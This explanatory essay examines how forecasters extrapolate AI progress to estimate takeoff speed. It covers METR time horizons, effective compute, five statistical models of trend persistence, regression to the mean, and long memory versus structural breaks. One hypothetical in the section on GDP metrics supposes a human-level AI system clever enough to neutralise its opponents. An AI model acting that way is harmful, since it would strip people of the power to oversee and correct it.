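# Mean reversion and persistence in arguments about AI takeoff speed

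## What takeoff speed means and what its forecasts extrapolate

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability, or to transforming the economy. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so forecasters estimate its speed by extending past trends in how much companies spend on computing, how much computing a dollar buys, how fast methods improve, and how well AI models do on tests. Their estimates depend heavily on what they assume will happen after one of these trends departs from its past course, and they often don't state that assumption.

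Forecasts made in 2026 start from similar records of recent AI progress but differ over whether its pace will continue. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of software task that models can complete. Between 2019 and early 2025 that length doubled about every seven months. For models released since 2024 the doubling time has been closer to half that, and in November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong early in 2026, expected the pace to fall back in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer expand reinforcement learning (training by graded trial and error) so quickly. In March, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR,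 considered the possibility that the new pace would last through the year in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By November, Cotra was considering a more drastic possibility in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). AI now speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, and if that acceleration compounds, Cotra wrote, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

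### Ways to time a takeoff

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff in clock time. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* describes his interval as running from a roughly human-level system to one that vastly exceeds the combined intellectual powers of present-day humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, and a fast one lasts minutes to days. Some critics would rather measure takeoff in terms of the work needed to make such systems safe, since two years is a long time if the safety research needs one year but a short time if it needs ten. The amount of work is harder to measure than clock time, though Bostrom's end points are also vague.

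Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, measured takeoff from an earlier point, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to the point when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that AI is capable of the tasks and that there is enough computing power to run the copies needed to replace every human doing them. Davidson chose this interval because AI well short of human level could already have huge effects, and because the more important disagreements seemed to concern that earlier period.

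The measure describes what AI could do, though firms may take years to use it. It also depends on which tasks it counts. If AI automates AI research before most other work, then by the time it can do 20% of the tasks in the whole economy, it can do a larger share of AI research, and progress has already sped up. The same sequence of events therefore gives a shorter interval for the whole economy than for AI research alone.

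A third approach uses world output. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before the first one-year doubling begins. At 3% growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. A slow takeoff, by this definition, therefore includes a period of very rapid growth before an even faster one. The definition has the advantage of using output, which statisticians already measure.

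Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that economic output is a late and noisy effect of AI ability. Kokotajlo cares most about the point at which people lose most of their power to reduce the danger from AI, which could come years before growth rates change. Two hypothetical cases show how much AI ability and economic growth can diverge. In the first, AI improves gradually and in full view, but new technology takes years to spread. When it does, growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%. In the second, a government project suddenly produces a human-level system that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The system is clever enough to neutralise its opponents but too expensive to transform the economy, so output accelerates gently enough to count as slow by Christiano's test.

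Some writers also reserve the word "takeoff" for AI progress that speeds up further AI progress. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* contrasts a world without this feedback, where the field advances at a constant rate, with worlds where the feedback builds gradually or arrives suddenly. Under this usage, progress at a constant rate is not a takeoff, no matter how advanced AI eventually becomes.

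Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, the question of when takeoff starts. A forecaster with short timelines might still expect a slow takeoff, with human-level AI in 2028 and superintelligence ten years later. Someone else might expect human-level AI only in 2045 but superintelligence within six months of it, which would be a fast takeoff despite long timelines. In practice the two are related, because a steeper trend in capabilities both brings human-level AI sooner and shortens the time from there to superintelligence. Both also depend on the definition of "human-level". A forecaster who applies the term to a weaker system will predict an earlier start and a takeoff longer by the same amount, while expecting the same events.

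### Level, slope and doubling time

The level of a quantity is its value at a given date, such as the number of calculations in the largest training run of 2025. Most quantities in AI forecasting grow by multiplication, so analysts plot them on a logarithmic scale, where equal vertical distances stand for equal multiples and the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Growth at a steady percentage rate, which curves upwards ever more steeply on an ordinary graph, becomes a straight line on this scale. The slope of that line is the growth rate.

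Doubling time is another way to state the slope. A quantity that doubles every *D* months multiplies by 2^(12/*D*) in a year. A seven-month doubling time gives a yearly multiple of 2^1.71, or about 3.3, and a 3.5-month doubling time gives 2^3.43, or about 11. Halving the doubling time doubles the slope but squares the yearly multiple, so "twice as fast" can describe a change from 3.3-fold to 11-fold yearly growth.

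The difference between level and slope matters most once a fast stretch ends. Suppose, as *METR Time Horizons* does, that two years of 3.5-month doublings give way to the old seven-month rate. Those two years contain nearly seven doublings where the old trend would have had about three and a half, so the level ends up some 11 times higher. After that, the new line runs parallel to the old one, and AI stays two years ahead of its earlier schedule for good. To rejoin the old line, progress would have to run slower than the old rate for a while. If it stopped altogether, the old line would take two years to catch up. A forecaster who predicts "a return to trend" could mean that progress returns to the old rate or that it rejoins the old line.

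A steeper slope means a shorter takeoff. If the starting and finishing milestones were a factor of 10,000 apart in some input, tenfold growth a year would cover the distance in four years and hundredfold growth in two. These times are correct only if the slope stays constant. If better AI raises the growth rate during the takeoff, a calculation from the initial slope overstates how long the takeoff lasts.

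### The quantities that forecasts extend

Many forecasts work with effective compute, which Cotra describes as the product of the computing power that goes into training a model and the gains from better methods. Training compute itself depends on how much a company spends and how much computing each dollar buys. Roughly, then:

effective compute = spending on computing × computing power per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

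The last term captures algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same result with less computing power. Because the three terms multiply, their slopes on a logarithmic scale add up to the slope of the total. In an invented example, spending doubles each year, computing power per dollar grows 1.4-fold, and algorithmic efficiency grows 2.8-fold, so the total grows about eightfold a year, or three doublings. If spending levelled off, the total would grow only fourfold a year, even though chips and methods kept improving at the same rates.

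Doubling the overall slope in this example through algorithms alone would require algorithmic progress to triple, from 1.5 to 4.5 doublings a year. Cotra makes a similar calculation for the AI company Anthropic and puts the necessary increase at perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. A forecast that overall progress will speed up therefore implies a proportionally larger speedup in whichever part is supposed to drive it.

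Other forecasts extrapolate measured capability instead of inputs. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR determines how long human experts need for each of its software tasks, fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to that length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon thus describes how difficult the tasks are, but the AI usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

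A composite capability index combines scores from many tests into one number, so models can be compared even when no single test covers them all. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, uses 41 benchmarks and jointly estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty. Its units are arbitrary, with the scale set by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

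### What "the trend will continue" leaves open

AI progress can look steady or explosive depending only on which quantity is plotted. According to Epoch AI, a gain of five points on the index corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, a model series that gains ten points every year also quadruples its time horizon every year. The index rises in a straight line, while the time horizon curves upwards on an ordinary scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that these are essentially one picture with two different vertical axes, and argues that neither axis measures capability itself. Equal steps on the graph need not be equal improvements. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives the example that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours,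 although both are tenfold increases.

Epoch AI holds that the absolute slope of its index means nothing, but that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. Lewis doubts that a change in slope shows this, because designers aim new benchmarks at what is hard for current models, so a change in the tests could be mistaken for a change in the models. The results also depend on the choice of tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 times longer than those for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than those for real work inside Google, all at 80% reliability. A trend in one of these quantities can continue while the trend in the other changes.

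A forecaster must also specify whether the level, the slope, or the rise in the slope will continue. If the level continues along its old line, any surplus from a fast stretch must disappear. If the slope continues, the forecaster still needs to say whether it is the old slope or the new one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares curves ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and for any single measure, several of the accelerating curves predicted later data well. Curves that nearly coincide over past data can differ greatly a few years out.

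A forecast also depends on which past period it extrapolates. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports one measure over three periods, and the table applies each result to the 320-minute horizon that METR estimated for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025.

| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon twelve months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
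| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17-fold | 93 hours |

Every row extends a constant slope from the same starting level, but the window used to estimate the slope differs, and the resulting forecasts span a factor of nearly five. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied a horizon of just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised the forecast to 24 hours in case the recent trend was the better guide. About five weeks later, METR's estimate for a new model was already around 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. The slope also depends on the tasks. When METR revised its task set, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 for a largely overlapping group of models.

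The meaning of "twice as fast" also depends on the baseline. In *METR Time Horizons*, the phrase compares progress since 2024 with progress in the years before. In November 2026, people began applying it to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), where it describes progress at Anthropic since October 2025. The baseline for that claim is March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so it falls within the period that the earlier claim counts as fast. If both claims held for a single quantity, progress would now be four times as fast as before 2024. The choice of models matters here too, since the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anyone who now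 predicts a return to the old pace has to specify whether "old" means before 2024 or before October 2025.

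## Five ways a trend can respond to a surprise

When a measure of AI ability that had doubled every seven months starts doubling every three and a half, it could later fall back to its old trend line. It could also keep the extra gains but return to the old pace, either at once or gradually. Or it could continue at the new pace, or speed up further. Statisticians have a model for each of these five cases. Each model gives an exact rule for what follows a shock, which is the part of a change that the model did not predict.

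In the equations below, *x(t)* is the base-2 logarithm of the measure in month *t*, so adding 1 to *x* doubles the measure. Normally *x* grows by *b* each month, which is 1/7 if the measure doubles every seven months. The shocks *e(t)* and *u(t)* average zero.

### The five models

The simplest model is a **fixed trend line** with noise around it:

x(t) = a + b × t + e(t)

The constant *a* sets the height of the line. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) points out that analysts have usually fitted Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, in this way. Each month's value depends only on the date and that month's shock. If a good month puts the measure one doubling above the line, the best forecast for the next month is back on the line, a pattern called level reversion. To get there, the measure must shrink or grow more slowly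 than usual. A forecaster who knows the right line can predict ten years ahead as accurately as one month ahead, because shocks don't accumulate.

In a **random walk with drift**, each month starts from wherever the last one ended:

x(t) = x(t−1) + b + e(t)

In a random walk with drift, a shock of one doubling is permanent, because all later growth builds on a level that includes it. Stock and Watson (1988), in *Variable Trends in Economic Time Series*, call that level a "new base". Expected growth is still *b*, whatever the previous month's shock. Shocks accumulate, so forecasts become less certain the further ahead they reach. To show the risk of using a fixed line instead, Stock and Watson made two forecasts of American output in 1987, one by extending its growth in the 1950s and the other by extending its growth in the 1960s. The forecasts were far from each other and from the actual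 figure, and their margins of error were much too narrow. Farmer and Lafond also found that the random walk forecasts technology costs better on average than a fixed line.

The next model gives the growth rate a history of its own, so that a fast stretch fades gradually. This is a **fading growth rate**:

x(t) = x(t−1) + g(t)
g(t) = b + r × (g(t−1) − b) + u(t)

Here *g(t)* is growth in month *t*, and *r* (between 0 and 1) is the share of last month's excess growth that carries over into this month. The half-life of the excess is ln 0.5 / ln *r* months, so an *r* of 0.944 gives a half-life of about 12 months. *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models* (Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a balance between recent information and information from the distant past.

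A shock to growth has a lasting effect on the level even though the growth rate recovers. If a breakthrough raises growth by one doubling a year, it adds 1/12 of a doubling in the first month. If that extra growth halves every 12 months, the total gain is 1/12 ÷ (1 − *r*), or about one and a half doublings. Growth returns to *b*, but the measure stays almost three times as high as it would have been.

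If *r* equals 1, the excess never fades, and the result is a **wandering growth rate**:

g(t) = g(t−1) + u(t)

The growth rate is now itself a random walk, as *Multivariate Bayesian Structural Time Series Model* (2018) notes. It has no long-run average to return to, and the best forecast of future growth is today's growth. The same breakthrough therefore adds one doubling after a year and five after five years. This is slope persistence, though only on average, since later shocks could push growth either way. Those shocks make long-range forecasts very uncertain, and Brodersen and colleagues warn that the forecast intervals often become implausibly wide. Stock and Watson considered this model for American output and judged that the ordinary random walk fitted better.

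At the other extreme, when *r* is 0, excess growth disappears within a month and the equations reduce to the random walk with drift. So people who expect growth to return to normal immediately and people who expect the faster growth to last may disagree only about the value of *r*. The models that Brodersen and colleagues use also allow separate shocks to the level and to the growth rate. A surprisingly good AI model could be either kind of shock, and the forecasts differ greatly depending on which it was.

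Finally, in **self-reinforcing growth** the rate rises with the level. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, which supported the scenario *AI 2027*, used a simple version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before:

time taken by the nth doubling = T × (1 − c)^(n−1)

The first doubling takes *T* months, and each later doubling takes a fraction *c* less time than the one before, where *c* is 0.1 here. The doubling times form a geometric series, which *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* uses to show that the measure has doubled ln(1 − *c* × *s*/*T*) / ln(1 − *c*) times after *s* months. Infinitely many doublings fit into *T*/*c* months, which is 35 months if the first takes 3.5.

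In this case, a shock to the level also changes later growth. If a lucky discovery produces the first doubling immediately, every later doubling comes 3.5 months sooner. Two years later, the lead has grown from one doubling to about 3.6, because each doubling takes much less time by then.

Lifland and Jurkovic thought the length of tasks AI can do might double faster and faster. For people, the step from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one day to two, and the same might be true of AI. This reason is separate from the possibility that growth could reinforce itself because AI speeds up AI research. Lifland gave shortening doubling times a 45% chance and Jurkovic 40%. They gave constant doubling times 45% and 50%, respectively, and each gave lengthening ones 10%.

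### Two claims called mean reversion

"Mean reversion" is as ambiguous as "a return to trend". It can mean level reversion, in which AI loses the ground it gained in a fast stretch, or slope reversion, in which only the pace returns to normal. The random walk with drift has slope reversion without level reversion, so two people can describe it correctly and still draw opposite conclusions. A sceptic can say that fast growth doesn't last, and someone more worried about AI can answer that the gains are permanent and human-level systems will arrive years earlier than expected.

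If a surprise permanently raises the level of a trend and the slope then returns to normal, takeoff starts sooner but is no faster. Getting from human-level AI to something far beyond it takes as long as it would have before.

When economists write about mean reversion in countries, they usually mean that slopes, or growth rates, revert. Pritchett and Summers (2014), in *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, argue that China's rapid growth would probably not last, since a country's growth in one decade only weakly predicts its growth in the next. They estimate a coefficient of about 0.3, where 1 would mean simple extrapolation and 0 would mean that past growth didn't help predict future growth. This coefficient plays the same role as *r* above, but over decades instead of months. If it were 0, China would grow like an average country from then on, but would keep the income it had already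 gained.

### A worked example

Suppose an indicator stands at 1 hour and has always doubled every 7 months. For the next 24 months it doubles every 3.5 months instead. That makes 24/3.5 = 6.86 doublings, and 2^6.86 is about 116, so it reaches 116 hours. On the old trend, it would have doubled 24/7 = 3.43 times and reached 10.8 hours. The question is where the indicator stands at month 48, two years after the fast stretch ends.

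The past two years make no difference to the fixed trend line. It reaches 48/7 = 6.86 doublings, or 116 hours, at month 48. The indicator was already at 116 hours in month 24, so it has made no net progress since then.

If the slope reverts immediately, as in the random walk with drift, the indicator gains 3.43 doublings on top of the 6.86 it already has. The total of 10.29 doublings puts it at about 1,250 hours (2^10.29).

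If the growth rate fades back to normal, the indicator gains the normal 3.43 doublings over the next two years, plus some from the remaining excess. At month 24 the excess is 1/3.5 − 1/7 = 1/7 of a doubling per month. If it halves smoothly every 12 months, it adds 1/7 × 12/ln 2 × (1 − 1/4) = 1.85 doublings. Including the doublings before month 24, the total is 12.14, or about 4,500 hours. Calculating in monthly steps would move the hours figure up or down by about 4%, depending on when the fading begins.

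If the new slope persists, the indicator doubles 6.86 times over the next two years, as it did over the last two. That brings the total to 13.71 doublings and the indicator to about 13,400 hours.

With self-reinforcing growth, the first doubling after month 24 takes 3.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The number of doublings between months 24 and 48 is ln(1 − 24/35) / ln 0.9 = 10.99. Adding the 6.86 doublings from the first 24 months gives 17.84, which brings the trend to about 235,000 hours.

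| Model | Doublings, months 24 to 48 | Level at month 48 | Doubling time at month 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trend line (level reversion) | 0 | 116 hours | 7 months |
| Random walk with drift (immediate slope reversion) | 3.43 | about 1,250 hours | 7 months |
| Fading growth rate (excess halves every 12 months) | 5.28 | about 4,500 hours | 5.6 months |
| Wandering growth rate (slope persistence) | 6.86 | about 13,400 hours | 3.5 months |
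| Self-reinforcing growth (each doubling 10% shorter) | 10.99 | about 235,000 hours | 1.1 months |

All of these forecasts start from the same 24 months of data, but the highest is about 2,000 times the lowest. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on time horizons, uses 167 working hours per month. At that rate, the forecasts range from about three weeks of human work to more than a century.

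The first row is hard to believe if taken literally. Under the equation for a fixed line, the indicator would drop from 116 hours to about 12 in one month and then climb back. A price or a harvest could do that, but AI companies would still know how to build their best models. A more plausible version is a long stall, in which ability stays at 116 hours until the old line catches up. Something would still have to cause the stall, and two years of surprises all in the same direction would already be strong evidence that the shocks were not temporary noise.

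The next two rows differ only in how quickly the excess fades. A half-life of 6 months gives about 2,800 hours, and one of 24 months gives about 6,900. The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* expected gives a result close to the random walk's.

The last row depends far more on its assumption. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last, the indicator would reach about 34,000 hours. If each took 15% less, it would become infinite after 3.5/0.15 = 23.3 months, within the two years. Lifland and Jurkovic originally used 10% without any range of uncertainty, which *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* describes as one of the forecast's worst faults. The critique also points out that the date of infinity doesn't depend on the starting level, so an AI that could manage only a nanosecond of human work would reach infinity on the same day as one that could manage an hour. Many other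 curves also accelerate, so a recent speed-up is weak evidence for this one in particular.

An AI could have an infinite time horizon without having infinite ability. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecast from the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that some AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite. That supports some upward bend in the curve, but it doesn't establish the 10% figure or when the bend begins.

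The table's last column matters most for takeoff speed. According to the AI Futures Project, a fast takeoff usually requires a feedback loop in which each doubling of capability takes less time than the last. Only self-reinforcing growth has that property built in, whereas under slope persistence every doubling takes the same amount of time.

### Slowdowns that come from selection

A fast stretch can be followed by a slower one even when the underlying trend hasn't changed. Flight instructors once told the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that trainees got worse after praise and better after criticism. According to the economics site econlife, the pattern was real, but the instructors had misidentified its cause. An unusually good flight is partly luck, so the next one is likely to be more ordinary whatever the instructor does. Pritchett and Summers compare their finding to the supposed curse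 of appearing on the cover of *Time*. The magazine picks people at their peak, so many of them do worse afterwards.

Regression to the mean can happen even if every growth rate is permanent. Suppose 60 indicators always grow by 2 doublings a year and 30 always grow by 3. Each year, new measurement errors make growth look one doubling too low for a third of each group and one doubling too high for another third. An analyst selects every indicator that seems to have grown by 3 doublings or more.

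Twenty of the slower group qualify, all because of a favourable error. Twenty of the faster group also qualify, ten with a measured growth of 3 and ten with 4. The 40 chosen indicators therefore average (20 × 3 + 10 × 3 + 10 × 4)/40 = 3.25 doublings. The following year their errors average zero, and the same 40 average (20 × 2 + 20 × 3)/40 = 2.5. Measured growth has fallen by nearly a quarter, though every indicator grew as fast as before. An analyst who looked for a cause, such as a shortage of chips, would be making the instructors' mistake.

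The invented case also shows why a weak link between past and future growth doesn't prove that growth rates revert. Across all 90 indicators, only a quarter of any above-average growth measured in one year shows up in the next, close to the 0.3 that Pritchett and Summers found. Looking further ahead helps to distinguish noisy measurement from real reversion. If the rates are permanent and the measurements noisy, a quarter of the excess still shows up two years later, but if the excess really fades by three quarters a year, only about a sixteenth remains. In Pritchett and Summers's data, the link weakens as the gap between periods grows, with coefficients of 0.15 and roughly zero when the periods are two decades apart. So at least part of the slowdown in fast-growing countries seems to be real.

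Errors in a measured level are even more deceptive, because they can make an indicator seem to return to a fixed line. Suppose an indicator actually rises from 0 to 2 to 4 doublings over two years, but the middle measurement is one doubling too high. The recorded values are then 0, 3 and 4. The error adds one doubling to the first year's growth and takes one from the second's, so growth appears to surge to 3 doublings and then slump to 1.

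People singled out the recent stretch of AI progress because it looked fast, so it is probably subject to some regression to the mean. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* expressed low confidence in its estimate for 2024–2025 alone, because the period contained only seven frontier models. One flattering measurement affects an estimate from such a short record more than it would affect one from a long record.

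In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) checked one source of error directly by recalculating METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down, or about 1.2 doublings, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that affects all models alike raises or lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope. The slope could still be biased if METR's more skilled testers tended to get the harder tasks, because the human times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

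### The choice of scale

Whether growth has sped up depends on whether the scale is linear or logarithmic. An indicator that starts at 1 hour and doubles every seven months has a constant slope on a logarithmic graph, but it gains 2.3 hours in the first year, 7.5 in the second, 25 in the third and 81 in the fourth.

The scale also changes what "back to the old rate" means. In the worked example, slope reversion on a logarithmic scale gave about 1,250 hours at month 48. A forecaster who measured the old rate in hours per year would predict only about 117. The indicator had risen from about 0.09 hours to 1 in the two years before the fast stretch, so this forecaster would add another 0.9 hours to 116. Even runaway growth can look steady on a suitable scale. The self-reinforcing curve in the example becomes a straight line when the logarithm of the indicator is plotted against the logarithm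 of the time left until it becomes infinite.

A logarithmic scale is a natural choice for costs, because a 10% saving means much the same thing at any price. It is harder to justify for ability. Lewis contrasts ability with temperature, where one degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale. No measure of AI ability has units like that. Lewis points out that if hours of human work were such a unit, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything that came before Opus 4.5.

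Taking logarithms doesn't guarantee equal steps either. Fithian finds that the logarithm of human time tracks the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI reasonably well overall, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. GPT-4's estimated horizon of 4 minutes is inside that range, and its successors had to cross the rest of it. Part of any change in slope over that range could therefore come from the tasks rather than from a change in how fast the models improved.

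## How long memory and regime change differ, and why short records confuse them

In the fading-growth model, a surge's extra growth is almost gone after a few half-lives. With **long memory**, by contrast, the excess fades quickly at first and then ever more slowly, so a fast decade still has some influence many years later. With **regime change**, the average growth rate moves to a new value and stays there until something moves it again. Long memory and regime change lead to different forecasts after a fast stretch, but they can look almost identical in a short record.

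### Long memory

Statisticians measure memory with the autocorrelation at lag *k*, which is the correlation between each value in a series and the value *k* periods earlier. Take a yearly growth rate. If 70% of any excess carries over to the next year, the autocorrelation is 0.7^*k*, which is down to 0.03 at ten years. In a long-memory series it falls as a power of the lag instead, as Diebold and Inoue (1999), in *Long Memory and Structural Change*, explain:

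autocorrelation at lag k ≈ c × k^(2d − 1)

Here *c* is a constant and *d*, the fractional differencing parameter, lies between 0 and 0.5. If *d* is 0.3, the exponent is −0.4, so making the lag ten times longer multiplies the autocorrelation by about 0.40, whether the lag goes from 10 to 100 years or from 100 to 1,000. In the simplest model with this *d*, the autocorrelation is 0.43 at one year, 0.17 at ten and 0.07 at a hundred. These autocorrelations are lower than those under the 70% rule for the first three years and higher from the fourth year on.

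The parameter is named after differencing, which means replacing each value with its change since the previous one. Pure noise needs no differencing, a random walk needs one round to become noise, and a long-memory series needs a fraction of a round.

The Hurst exponent *H* also measures this property, and for a series like this one it equals *d* + 0.5. An *H* of 0.5 means no long memory, a higher value means that fast years tend to follow fast years, even many years later, and a lower value means that growth tends to reverse. Over *T* years, total growth typically differs from its expected value by an amount proportional to *T*^*H*. The typical difference is therefore 10 times larger over a hundred years than over one if *H* is 0.5, and about 40 times larger if *H* is 0.8.

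A high *H* means little if the analyst calculates it from a level that is trending upwards. *Leveraging latent persistency in United States patent and trademark applications* (Daizadeh, 2021) used monthly counts from 1977 to 2016 and found that *H* rose from about 0.5 to nearly 1. Daizadeh suggested that research spending and new patent laws had made innovation more persistent. But the counts rose several-fold over those years, and any series that rises so much will have high months next to high months and low months next to low ones, which raises *H*. Daizadeh's own tests showed that the counts needed differencing first. To learn whether a period of fast growth will last, an analyst would have to calculate *H* from the growth rate.

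Long memory can arise without any single cause that lasts for decades. Diebold and Inoue describe a result by the economist Clive Granger, who showed that adding up many series with short memories can produce one with a long memory if their shocks fade at suitably varied rates. The fast-fading shocks die out first, so the total fades more and more slowly. A national economy is a sum of this kind, and an AI index that combines dozens of benchmarks may be one too.

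### Regime change and the tests for it

Campbell and Perron (1991), in *Pitfalls and Opportunities*, distinguish "regular shocks", which arrive every period, from rare "big shocks" that permanently alter the trend. A regime change, or structural break, is a big shock that can move the trend line up or down, change its slope, or both.

An analyst who knows the date of a possible break from an outside source can fit one trend to the whole record, then separate trends before and after that date, and check whether the fit improves by more than chance would explain. If the date is unknown, the analyst has to search for it and apply a stricter threshold to make up for the search. The Zivot–Andrews test does this to check whether shocks are permanent once the trend is allowed one break. It tries every date and uses the one least favourable to permanent shocks. With the Bai–Perron method, the analyst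 can look for several breaks, choosing the dates that leave the smallest errors and testing whether each extra break improves the fit enough to keep.

These methods treat breaks as past events and give no probability of another. The economist James Hamilton's Markov-switching model gives one. In it, growth alternates between a fast and a slow regime, with a fixed chance each period of staying in the current regime. If that chance is 90% a year in both regimes, each regime lasts ten years on average. The expected excess over long-run average growth then shrinks by a fifth each year, just as in a fading-growth model, but in any actual history growth would stay fast and then drop all at once.

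The table shows how much of a fast stretch's extra growth a forecaster should expect to see later. It assumes that growth was average before the stretch began or, in the two-regime case, that the forecaster knows the fast regime has not ended.

| Behaviour of the growth rate | Excess expected next year | Excess expected in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the excess carries over each year | 70% | 3% |
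| Long memory (*d* = 0.3), after two fast years | 41% | 11% |
| Long memory (*d* = 0.3), after ten fast years | 62% | 28% |
| Two regimes, 90% chance of staying in each | 80% | 11% |
| One permanent break | 100% | 100% |

Under the 70% rule, only the latest year matters, but with long memory the length of the fast stretch matters too, so each additional fast year is a reason to expect more of them. The permanent break is the same thing as slope persistence.

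### The dispute over American output

Economists have argued since the 1980s over whether recessions do permanent damage, and the argument depended on these distinctions. A series has a unit root if ordinary shocks to it are permanent, as in a random walk. Nelson and Plosser (1982), in *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*, tested 14 long yearly American series and could not reject a unit root in 13 of them. They took this as evidence that most disturbances came from the supply side of the economy, such as changes in technology, since the effects of shifts in demand should wear off.

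*The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (Perron, 1989) showed that a single break could produce the same test result. Suppose output stays close to one line until 1929 and to a lower, parallel line afterwards. No single line fits the whole record, so a standard test cannot distinguish the series from a random walk, even with unlimited data. When Perron allowed for a drop in level in 1929, he could reject the unit root in 11 of the 14 series. For quarterly output after the Second World War, he allowed for a change of slope at the 1973 oil shock and again rejected the unit root. Almost all the shocks had been temporary, except the crash and the oil shock.

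Perron's conclusion depends on treating those two events as outside the process that generates ordinary shocks. It also depends on how he chose the dates. Everyone knew that something had happened in 1929 and 1973, partly from looking at the same data. Christiano (1988) had already worked out how much this matters in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, a response to an earlier version of Perron's argument. Christiano used 158 quarters of post-war output and an *F* statistic, which is larger the more a break improves the fit. By the standard tables, a value above 3.1 should occur by chance only 5% of the time.

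Christiano then generated 1,000 artificial histories that contained no break. For a break at a fixed date in the middle of the record, the correct 5% threshold was 5.5, which differs from the standard threshold because the standard tables are unreliable in samples this small. For an analyst who tries every date and keeps the largest value, the correct threshold was 10.2. The largest value in the real data was 6.14, for a break in early 1950. According to the standard tables, the probability of a value that large without a break was 0.3%, but after allowing for the search it was over 40%. An analyst who searched every date and used the standard threshold would have found a statistically significant break in 98% of the artificial histories.

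The evidence for a break at the oil shock is also weak. Its *F* of 3.17 just passes the standard test, but an analyst who would have accepted the best date anywhere in the 1970s should expect a value that high 60 to 75% of the time even if there was no break. Christiano acknowledged that the strictest threshold probably misses many real breaks. But the true odds depend on how the analyst found the date, and nobody can write a formula for a process that can include a colleague's remark about a chart. Anyone who sees a bend in an AI trend around 2024 and then tests for a break in 2024 has the same problem.

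When economists reran Perron's yearly series without fixing the break date in advance, they found weaker evidence against permanent shocks in many of them and stronger evidence in several. Rudebusch (1992), in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, found that the competing models describe many of these series very differently, but the usual tests have little power to distinguish them. Christiano's two models of post-war output, for example, fit equally well and give similar predictions for the first two or three quarters after a shock. But in one, an unexpected 1% rise in output grows to about 1.4% and then gradually disappears, while in the other it grows to 1.6% and stays there permanently.

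### How each imitates the other

Rare breaks can also produce the statistical signs of long memory. Suppose a technology improves by an average of 2 doublings a year for 50 years and 3 doublings a year for the next 50, with independent yearly noise that has a standard deviation of half a doubling. The average over the century is 2.5. Most pairs of years a decade apart fall in the same half, so their growth rates tend to be on the same side of 2.5, which makes them correlated. The expected autocorrelation is about 0.49 at one year, 0.35 at ten and 0.20 at twenty. If a fixed share of the excess carried over each year, starting from 0.49, the correlation would be below 0.001 by the tenth year. An analyst who saw the slower decline would suspect long memory, although the growth rate has no memory apart from one change in its average.

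Diebold and Inoue proved a general version of this. With long memory, the variance of a running total grows in proportion to *T*^(2*d* + 1). It can grow the same way in a series with occasional random breaks if breaks become rarer as the record gets longer. If the expected number of breaks stays constant regardless of the record's length, the apparent *d* is 0.5. *Long Memory and Regime Switching* (2001), the published version, stresses that the confusion can persist even in very long records if there is only a small amount of switching.

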